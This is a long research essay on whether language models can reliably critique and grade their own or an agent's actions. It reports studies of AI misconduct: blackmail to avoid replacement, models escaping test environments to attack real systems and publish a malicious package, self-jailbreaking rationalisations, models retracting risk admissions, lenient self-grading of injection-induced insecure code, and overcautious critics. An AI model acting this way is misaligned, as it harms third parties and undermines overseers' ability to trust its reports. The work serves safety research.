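GPT-4's results show how an accurate model can get worse by reviewing its own answers. It first answered 191 of 200 mathematics questions correctly, so the review had far more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix. After one review, it had 183 right. The review must have spoiled at least eight correct answers, plus one more for every error it fixed. This is the same problem as false alarms, except that the model wrongly revises a correct answer instead of wrongly raising a flag.

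Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy then rose to 84.3% on the mathematics questions and 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Some of the common-sense gain comes from guessing again on multiple-choice questions. But the comparison suggests that the models were better at finding a new answer than at detecting when the first one was wrong.

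Some earlier successes depended on a weak first prompt. One paper had reported that a critique loop raised the share of required words a model included in its writing from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues told the model in the first prompt to use all the words, its first attempt included 82% of them, and adding the critique loop lowered that to 75%.

Kamoi and colleagues came to a similar view after surveying research up to May 2024. They found no major work showing that models can generally correct their own mistakes using only feedback they were prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as a list the model can verify item by item. Models revised well when the feedback was reliable, such as the results of running their code. Fine-tuning could also teach models to give better feedback, but it often took more than 100,000 examples.

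These findings are compatible with the success of the harm filters. Huang and colleagues suggest that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate but may struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. The reviewing model often shares the weakness that caused an arithmetic mistake. When an attacker gets a model to write something harmful, the model may have been able to recognise the harm all along. An unsteered critic should therefore be fairly good at noticing that a bank file is addressed to a stranger, but less good at noticing that the agent has misidentified the recipient.

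A model may be worse at critiquing output it wrote itself. One possible reason is the self-correction blind spot, a tendency to miss errors in one's own output, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) investigates. Another is the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

### Reflection in newer models

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a place to criticise themselves. But asking for more reflection has not helped much on long tasks. *ReFlect: An Effective Harness System* (2026), a different system from Bell and colleagues' *Reflect*, reports 360 runs on coding, mathematics, finance and other subjects, using two models of about 70 billion parameters. In a third of the runs, the model paused every three steps to go through a checklist, similar to the critique loops in some agent frameworks. It used more tokens, and its answers were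 no better. Each combination of model, method and subject covered only ten problems, so the test could have missed a small gain.

Results on safety are more encouraging. In the 2025 workshop paper *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had six models draft an answer as a helpful assistant, then judge and rewrite it as a critic in the same reply. The critic therefore had the hostile request in its context. One version of the critic had only a general instruction to reflect, while others had a set of ethical, legal or psychological tools. The table shows attack success rates on 480 harmful prompts, excluding cases where a model skipped the procedure and responded directly.

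| Model | Critic | Drafts | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | General reflection | 31.7% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ethical tools | 73.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | General reflection | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ethical tools | 44.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | General reflection | 56.6% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ethical tools | 40.5% | 20.1% |

DeepSeek-V3's fall from 73% to 9% overstates the critic's effect, because the drafts had become much worse. The model had the whole procedure in its instructions from the start, and may have drafted more freely because a strict critic would follow. Comparing the final answers is fairer, and there the ethical critic still did much better, with 9% against 26%. GPT-4o mini's drafts improved, so not every model drafts more laxly. Laxer drafting is acceptable in an agent only if the check comes before the action.

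The critics also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. With the psychological tools, Gemma 3 27B's score on questions about social bias fell from 90.0% to 83.9%. Of the 185 revisions that changed whether its answer was correct, 126 made a correct answer wrong, nearly always by changing it to "cannot be determined" when the text did support an answer. The same critic raised the model's score on questions about common misconceptions from 67.1% to 73.2%.

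A critic can also correctly identify a problem without changing what the model does. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied three sizes of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, and found that the models often noted a risk in their reasoning and then complied anyway. In one example, a user asks for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for mental disorders, including schizophrenia. The model reasons that it shouldn't spread misleading information, looks for a compromise, and writes the post.

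In that example the model already had a reminder in its prompt to behave responsibly. On average the reminder helped a lot, cutting attack success against the 14-billion-parameter model from 38.0% to 6.8% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues then measured how the reminder shifted the model's activations and added more of that shift, which is activation steering in a protective direction. This cut attack success further, to 3.0%. For the smallest model, attack success fell from 40.8% to 12.0% with the reminder and to 4.8% with steering as well.

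The measure of whether a model has noticed a risk is rather loose. It looks for words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in the model's reasoning, and the reminder itself contains "harmful", so a model could pass by repeating its instructions. But the essential oil example is hard to explain that way, and it supports asking for a separate verdict that software can act on.

Developers can also train models to reflect better, and two methods from January 2026 do this using outside information. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model reasons about safety rules before it responds. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, the training software adds a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be flawed, and the model tries again. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tunes a model on its own critiques, but keeps only those that pass a check against the known correct answers.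 Both methods require someone to already know which answers were bad. A deployed critic has no such help and must rely on what it learned in training.

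## Safety rules placed in the model's context

A critic in a deployed agent has no correct answers to check against, but constitutional prompting at least gives it a standard to apply. A model judging the email with the bank file would otherwise have to guess what the firm objects to. Given a rule against sending financial files outside the company, it only has to determine whether the attachment is a financial file and whether the address belongs to the company.

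A safety rule in the model's context is only text, like a planted email. It changes the model's behavior only if the model prioritizes it over conflicting text and judges that it applies to the case at hand. A model can wrongly decide that the rule doesn't apply while still appearing to respect it.

### Which instructions take priority

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of text in the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls its version the chain of command.

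| Level | Source of the instruction | Example for the supplier-email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself; nobody can override it | A ban on helping with serious crimes |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages | A rule OpenAI adds for one of its products |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | The firm's rule on financial files |
| User | The person using the application | An employee's request for a summary |
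| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that cues in the context can override | The usual style of a summary |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | The planted email |

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so the system prompt that the firm writes counts as a developer message.

The model is supposed to collect the candidate instructions and give each one the rank of the message it came in. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. A request inside a tool result doesn't become a candidate unless a higher-level instruction gives it authority. The planted request for the bank file should therefore fail even if the firm has no rule about financial files.

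That exception for delegated authority matters in ordinary office work. If an employee tells the agent to deal with whatever the suppliers ask for, the suppliers' emails gain some authority. The firm's rule should still stop the agent from sending out the bank file, because the developer outranks the employee. But the agent might carry out a request that no rule mentions, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details.

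The hierarchy offers less protection against other kinds of steering. A hostile persona in the firm's own instructions has the same rank as the rule on financial files, and when instructions of equal rank conflict, the model should follow the later one. Someone who can add a later message at that rank could therefore cancel the rule without violating the hierarchy. Altered weights are a deeper problem because the model learned the ranking in training, and further training can weaken it.

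Even an untampered model has only a learned tendency to follow the ranking. The application labels each message with its source, so a planted email can't change its own label, but the model may still follow the instructions in it.

### Prompting with a constitution and training on one

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec shape models mainly through training. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The firm's rule is a developer instruction, and it depends on this training. A model that had never learned to rank developers above tool results would have little reason to follow the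 rule rather than the planted email.

A trained principle stays in place when software compresses the context, but it has to be general, because Anthropic can't train Claude on every firm's list of approved addresses. A prompted rule can include such a list. Bad fine-tuning may weaken the trained principle, and although the prompted rule will still be in the context word for word, the altered model may no longer act on it.

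The two companies' documents also differ in how they guide a model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi described the new Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The contrast isn't absolute, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

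Judgement is useful in a safety check because no firm can list every bad action in advance. For example, a rule against sending financial files outside the company doesn't explicitly cover pasting account numbers into an email, but a model with judgement would block that too. Judgement also lets a model decide that a rule wasn't meant for the current case. That decision is sometimes right, such as when the recipient really is the firm's accountant, so training the model never to make it would make the model less useful.

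thezvi found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. One addition concerns evasion: the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An agent that may not email the bank file should not ask a sub-agent to do it. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level, which means that a user can now explicitly override it.

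### How much a rule in the prompt changes behaviour

In *Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders* (2023), Xie and colleagues wrapped each user message in a reminder to respond responsibly. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, from about 67% to 19%. That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but the reminder that Zheng and colleagues gave the newer Qwen3 models also reduced attack success considerably. Both reminders called for behaviour that the models had already learned in safety training.

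Explicit prohibitions worked less well when the model had a goal that conflicted with them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model. Many models attempted blackmail, although nobody had planted hostile instructions. When the researchers added plain prohibitions to the prompt, including one against using employees' personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% of runs to about 37%. The models often acknowledged the prohibition in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

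Rules in the prompt may be even less effective when the weights have been altered. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" attached. The model still wrote the insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% for a model trained on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% for the model before fine-tuning. Every output from the warning-trained model included the warning format, even when it contained insecure code, so a rule's presence in the output did not show that the model was following it.

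Enkhbayar then tried 15 system prompts to correct the learned behaviour:

| Type of system prompt | Effect on insecure code |
|---|---|
| Instruction to be secure | None |
| Role of a security expert | None |
| Instruction to reason about security first | None |
| Statement that security doesn't matter | Rose from 7% to 20% |
| Statement that the model's training may be compromised | Fell to 0% |

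The effective prompt in the last row gave the model a reason to distrust its own habits and contained no rule about code. Enkhbayar considers this compromised-training prompt impractical because a developer would already have to know about the problem and the model might start refusing too much. Related prompts instruct a model to watch for its own drift while someone steers its activations.

These results are only weak evidence. The 7% starting rate doesn't match the 76.7% measured earlier, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. All the rates of insecure code in the main experiment are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If the prompt tests were of similar size, 7% was two outputs, and a fall to 0% could easily be chance. The finding that safety prompts had no effect could also be chance, because a rate of 7% leaves little room for improvement.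 Both findings would be much stronger if the starting rate was really near 77%.

### Harmless assumptions that models invent

Reasoning models can also get around a rule by assuming something that makes the request acceptable. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science, though no user had tried to trick them. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model first wrote that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the request indicated this, and wrote the plan. Other models treated a request as hypothetical or as material for a story.

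Yong and Bach gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests and had another model score the answers for harm. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Afterwards, the rates ranged from about 60% to 95%. Between 20% and 60% of those harmful answers came with at least one sentence in which the model justified bypassing its own safeguards. GPT-5 identified these sentences, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' on 250 examples. The rest came with no such justification, so invented assumptions explain only some of the harmful answers.

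The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence against the strong form of the circularity objection, since training had made the models more compliant but left their verdicts almost unchanged. Brown and colleagues similarly found that graders recognised harmful requests even when the attack text was included in their input.

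However, the classification question came straight after the request, before the model had written any excuses. Yong and Bach examined the activations to see what these excuses, or self-jailbreaking sentences, did. They found one direction that tracked compliance and another that tracked perceived harm, meaning how harmful the model judged the request to be. Reasoning training had raised compliance, and the self-jailbreaking sentences were associated with lower perceived harm. When the researchers steered one model back towards perceiving harm just after such a sentence, it began refusing again. A grader that reads the agent's reasoning could therefore be more lenient than one that reads only the request. The paper also found that these sentences could jailbreak other models.

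These experiments tested refusals learned in training, with no rule in the prompt, so they don't measure how often a model would make an exception to a firm's written policy. But a model could easily apply the same kind of reasoning to a policy. The supplier-email agent could accept that financial files must stay inside the company, suppose that the outside address belongs to the accountants, and conclude that the rule allows accountants. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%, but the firm can't do this because it controls only the prompt.

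### Rules that seem not to apply in a simulation

In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden information. Their prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. A longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth and revised the explanation. The company had first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief.

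None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, so the models broke no written rule of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It remarked that the site seemed to be on the real internet and reasoned on its own that attacking the real PyPI would not be acceptable. Without abandoning that principle, it then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

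Anthropic showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the separate instances directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the researchers also paused the run at different points and asked the original model too. It acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers around the time it committed to the upload, in about 15% some 180 actions later, and in almost none by the time it published the package.

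Clearer evidence that the target was real changed what the model said more than what it did. The researchers replayed the moment just before the commitment with such evidence added. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

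Criticism didn't reliably help either. When the model had admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that the target was real, then lowered it to between 1% and 2% after the challenge.

A written rule did much better, as long as it was recent. Anthropic inserted a user message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when that message came last in the context, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without the message, it never stopped. The rule's wording and source were the same each time, so this is direct evidence that a rule can become less effective simply because the agent keeps working. Under OpenAI's chain of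 command, a model's own messages have no authority and shouldn't affect how it reads higher-ranking instructions, but the Claude model in these replays often disregarded the user's instruction after a few of its own turns.

A rule at the top of the supplier-email agent's system prompt may be hundreds of turns back by the time the agent writes to a stranger. The software that holds each email for review could repeat the rule immediately before asking for a verdict. The firm would have to test this on its own agent, because the replays measured whether the model stopped acting, not whether it gave an accurate verdict.

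Claude Opus 4.7 made a different excuse. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. The researchers replayed the run with extra text in various places:

| Text added to the run | Where it appeared | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|---|
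| None | – | 69% |
| Record showing the company had existed for years | Tool result | 67% |
| Banner saying access was not permitted | Tool result | 23% |
| Firm note saying access was prohibited | User turn | 0% |

The model already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission had a large effect. In most of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. The banner worked even though it came in a tool result, which has no authority under OpenAI's hierarchy but can still inform the model that the owner forbids access. The user's note worked better, but it was also more forceful, so the comparison doesn't show how much the user's higher authority mattered.

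Opus 4.7's answers about its own conduct depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. It said yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it had authorisation. When they followed up by asking who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A self-review that asks the agent to name the instruction permitting an action may therefore catch more unpermitted actions than one that asks whether the action is allowed. But the follow-up question somewhat leads the model towards a "no", so a firm would need to test it on permitted actions to learn its false alarm rate.

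Permission to stop was effective in another run. An internal research model went looking elsewhere after the test environment shut down its assigned target. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing the target in every replay. In replays that began later, after the model had started debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. A prompt that only forbids things may leave an agent with an impossible task and a strong incentive to find an exception to the rules.

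A model can also reinterpret an explicit prohibition. In later simulated tests, Anthropic recorded a model reasoning that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A separate model graded such reasoning for bias on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet.

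This kind of failure can happen without a false statement about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's new Spec includes a root-level rule, thezvi reports, requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. thezvi objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. This approach has a clear advantage over asking the model to work out whether its surroundings are real, because the rule applies either way. A firm could similarly specify that only addresses on a fixed list count as inside the company. The agent might still ignore that rule,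 but it could not satisfy the rule by supposing that a stranger is the accountant.

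## Why models judge their own actions too leniently

A fixed list of approved addresses removes one way for the supplier-email agent to justify a bad email, but the agent still has to judge an email it has just written. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when a user presents the same action in a fresh context. They call this self-attribution bias. Because the action is the same in both cases, a model's preference for its own style can't explain the difference.

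### Ten models and four sets of actions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by August 2025. The models rated four main sets of actions, either in the same turn as the action, in a later turn or in a fresh context.

| Set | The action | Who produced it | What the grader judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch (a set of code changes) for a reported software bug | The grader itself | Whether the patch was correct |
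| Code risk | A patch for a project containing planted text | The grader itself | How risky the patch was, and whether to approve it |
| Harmful computer use | Responses to 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | The researchers supplied it | How risky the action was |
| Document leaks | Emails sent in the agentic misalignment scenarios | The grader itself | How risky the leak was |

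The code-correctness set has an independent answer key, because each software project comes with tests that a correct patch must pass. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common enough to study.

The code-risk set bears most directly on the circularity objection because it tests how a steered model judges the action it was steered into. A prompt injection led models to write insecure code, and Khullar and colleagues discarded every run in which the model ignored it. The model then graded its own patch. Since every remaining patch has a security hole, the set can show how often a grader misses an unsafe patch but not how often it wrongly flags a safe one.

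### How large the effect is

On the code-correctness set, graders in a fresh context separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model graded its own patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Given 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the fresh grader rates the failing patch higher in about 1 pair, the later-turn grader in about 8 and the same-turn grader in about 11. The models inflated their ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, so moving the threshold can't restore the lost separation.

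On the code-risk set, the bias made a grader up to five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. This is the largest increase that Khullar and colleagues highlight, not an average over models. Its severity depends on how often the grader would approve such patches without the bias. If approvals rose from 4% to 20%, the grader would still stop four unsafe patches in five, but if they rose from 18% to 90%, it would stop only one in ten.

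In the most extreme cases, all document leaks, Claude Opus 4 rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when it judged the same leak as its own act. A threshold low enough to catch a leak rated 0 would flag every other action too. Swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer, whereas random noise would produce about as many in each direction.

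A model can judge its own action too leniently even when it didn't choose that action. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop version of the work, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues left out computer-use cases in which a model either refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one, and this may affect the results. The measured shifts therefore cover only cases in which the model accepted the action as its own. A model that objects to a bad action in its own history may be a better grader than these averages suggest, or it may be denying responsibility.

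### What triggers the leniency

To test whether knowing who took an action makes a model more lenient, Khullar and colleagues gave graders insecure patches in a fresh context and varied the stated author. In some prompts they told the grader that it had written the patch, in some that another model had, and in others they didn't name an author. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. They dropped well below that range when the patch was the model's own earlier output in the conversation. A firm that uses a fresh grader therefore probably doesn't need to hide from it which model wrote the email.

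When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets for hidden reasoning on the code-risk set, the bias didn't consistently decline with longer reasoning, though it weakened in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning makes the exchange less like the one that produced the action. That benefit would be separate from any gained by thinking harder about security.

Simpler experiments suggest that models judge themselves too leniently partly because they can see their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and then answered again, sometimes with their first answer visible and sometimes with it hidden. Seeing the first answer gave the models no new information, but it made them more confident in that answer and less willing to change it when the advice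 disagreed.

A model's earlier answer can also affect its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a single "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and measured the change in the log-odds of its answer to a second question. The first answer shifted the second at every level of confidence tested. This could matter for an agent that has already agreed that forwarding a file is part of its task and is then asked whether forwarding it is safe.

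The same work located much of the effect inside the models. In the smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, accounted for all of it. In models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%. Removing the activation direction that carried the effect left at most 14% of it. In 16 of 19 instruction-tuned models, the removal preserved at least 90% of answers to standalone questions. This method might eventually fix graders that share a conversation with the agent, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the experiments used yes-or-no questions instead of safety verdicts.

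### Why tests on stored actions miss it

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed collection of examples because this takes less compute than running the agent again and lets everyone compare results on the same cases. But this testing is off-policy, so it can miss self-attribution bias, which is mostly an on-policy effect.

When the patches came from another model, the AUROC in the later-turn format was 0.99, the same as in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 only when the model graded its own patches. A developer who tested only on another model's patches would conclude that asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is harmless, and might then set a threshold that misses far more bad patches once the agent grades its own.

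*Self-Attribution Bias* gives conflicting accounts of which model did the grading in this comparison. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 grading its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 grading GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the gap could reflect a difference between the two graders. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Khullar and colleagues also had models grade one another's patches in many combinations, and the inflation was concentrated where the same model wrote and graded the patch.

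Off-policy tests sometimes show bias. The researchers supplied the actions in the 200 computer-use scenarios, and ratings still shifted noticeably when those actions appeared in the model's own turn. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, the average shift differed in direction between models. A stored test can therefore show a bias, no bias or the reverse bias, and the developer could not infer from any of these results how the grader treats the agent's live actions.

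G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible explanation for why a model treats its own words differently from another model's words in the same place. They measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had just produced than on other text.

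Some models write more predictable text than others. To check that this didn't explain the result, G. and Lindsey had five models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and one another's answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in a base model, which has no assistant training. Placing the text in the assistant turn lowered entropy (uncertainty) further.

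Part of the reason seems to be that a model's own text is predictable to it. The text consists of tokens the model considered likely, and reading it makes the model's next predictions more certain, or lower in entropy. An email by another model, or by an employee who writes test cases, contains many small choices that the grader would not have made. G. and Lindsey did not measure whether low entropy makes a verdict lenient, so the link to self-attribution bias is a conjecture. It would fit the finding about stated authorship, though. When they asked models outright whether a response was their own, the models were often right, but their answers depended on a different internal mechanism from the drop in entropy.

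Off-policy tests have a further problem when the tester inserts an action into the assistant turn, a technique called prefilling, because the model may not treat the inserted text as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted passages that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that consistently chose indie games. When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these passages, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned a passage it had written. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong.

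In transcripts where the earlier assistant turns described serious misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned those turns 88% of the time. This may not show that the model can recognise its own actions. Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of comparable misconduct that it had really committed, so a model that disowned all bad behaviour would get the same score. On ordinary coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags that testing software had added to some messages also changed the answers considerably.

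If the firm pastes a stored email containing bank details into the agent's turn and asks for a risk score, the model may treat the email as someone else's and judge it more strictly than the live agent would.

### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above text of equal quality by other models or people. Self-preference depends on who wrote the text, whereas self-attribution bias depends on how the conversation presents the same action.

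Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at this recognition, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell roughly in line with it, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

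In these comparisons, swapping the labels on one of the two sets of articles made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favour the summary labelled as their own, even though another source had written it. On the other set, the swap made no clear difference. Stating authorship may matter more when a model chooses between two texts than when it rates one action for risk.

A model can reasonably prefer its own answer if that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it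 still chose its own 86% of the time. More capable models made fewer errors, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

Even the 86% doesn't establish favouritism, because models find it hard to judge problems they got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and asking again. If the judge favoured the replacement just as much, authorship hadn't caused its mistake. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, mistakes unrelated to authorship explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

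Some bias remained in Qwen2.5-72B. On mathematics, it gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being the better answer, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this result is based on only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict helped only in some cases and made some Qwen models more biased.

A model that grades its own work leniently may also be lenient toward everyone else's. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents reviewed 117 papers that the agents had written. Average scores from the strictest and the most lenient reviewer differed by 2.8 points. Every agent received its highest scores from Kimi Code, but Kimi Code did not rank its own papers first. A firm that saw only the scores Kimi Code gave its own papers could easily mistake this general leniency for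 self-preference.

### The self-correction blind spot

The other related effect concerns errors that a model leaves uncorrected in its own answer. For *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui put errors as simple as 1 + 1 = 3 either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then had the model continue. The test measured whether the model would correct the error without being asked to rate or review anything.

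Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn). For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, but 28% when it is in the model's own turn, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

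The inserted errors were deliberately off-policy, meaning the model hadn't made them itself. If a model fails to correct a mistake it really made, it may not know the right answer. If it corrects an inserted error in a user's message but not in its own output, it has the knowledge and isn't using it. However, because the errors were inserted, the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often models overlook their real mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch.

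Training explains much of the blind spot. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains polished answers and almost no examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

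This is a good reason to distinguish the blind spot from self-attribution bias, which persisted in reasoning models. A model may have learned to stop and recheck a sum but still rate its own risky email as low-risk when asked.

| Effect | What the experiment varies | Example result | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Whether the conversation presents an action as the grader's own | AUROC on a model's own patches falls from 0.99 to 0.89 | No reliable improvement |
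| Self-preference | Which model wrote the text | Qwen2.5-72B prefers its own wrong mathematics answer 86% of the time when the other answer is right | Mixed results |
| Self-correction blind spot | Whether the same error is in the model's turn or the user's | Average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 models | Small or absent in reasoning models |

### What a fresh context removes

Moving the supplier email to a fresh context takes it out of the model's own turn, which removes the condition for self-attribution bias. Any error in the email is then presented as someone else's, and Tsui's models did better with errors presented that way. The move should reduce self-preference less, because a fresh copy of the model has the same weights and may still favour text that resembles its own.

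These results weaken the second premise of the circularity objection, that whatever steered the model into an action also affects the model while it grades. On the code-risk set, models that had followed planted text and written insecure code were much less likely to approve that code in a fresh context. Their weights had not changed, so the planted text had not damaged their ability to judge the code.

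It is harder to say how much of the leniency in the original conversation came from the planted text. A model that rates its patch in the same turn still has both that text and its own work in context, and both could make the rating more lenient. The code-correctness set contained no planted text and the graders still got worse, so at least part of the failure comes from the form of the conversation. Developers can change that form, and some products already do by running the grader in a separate context.

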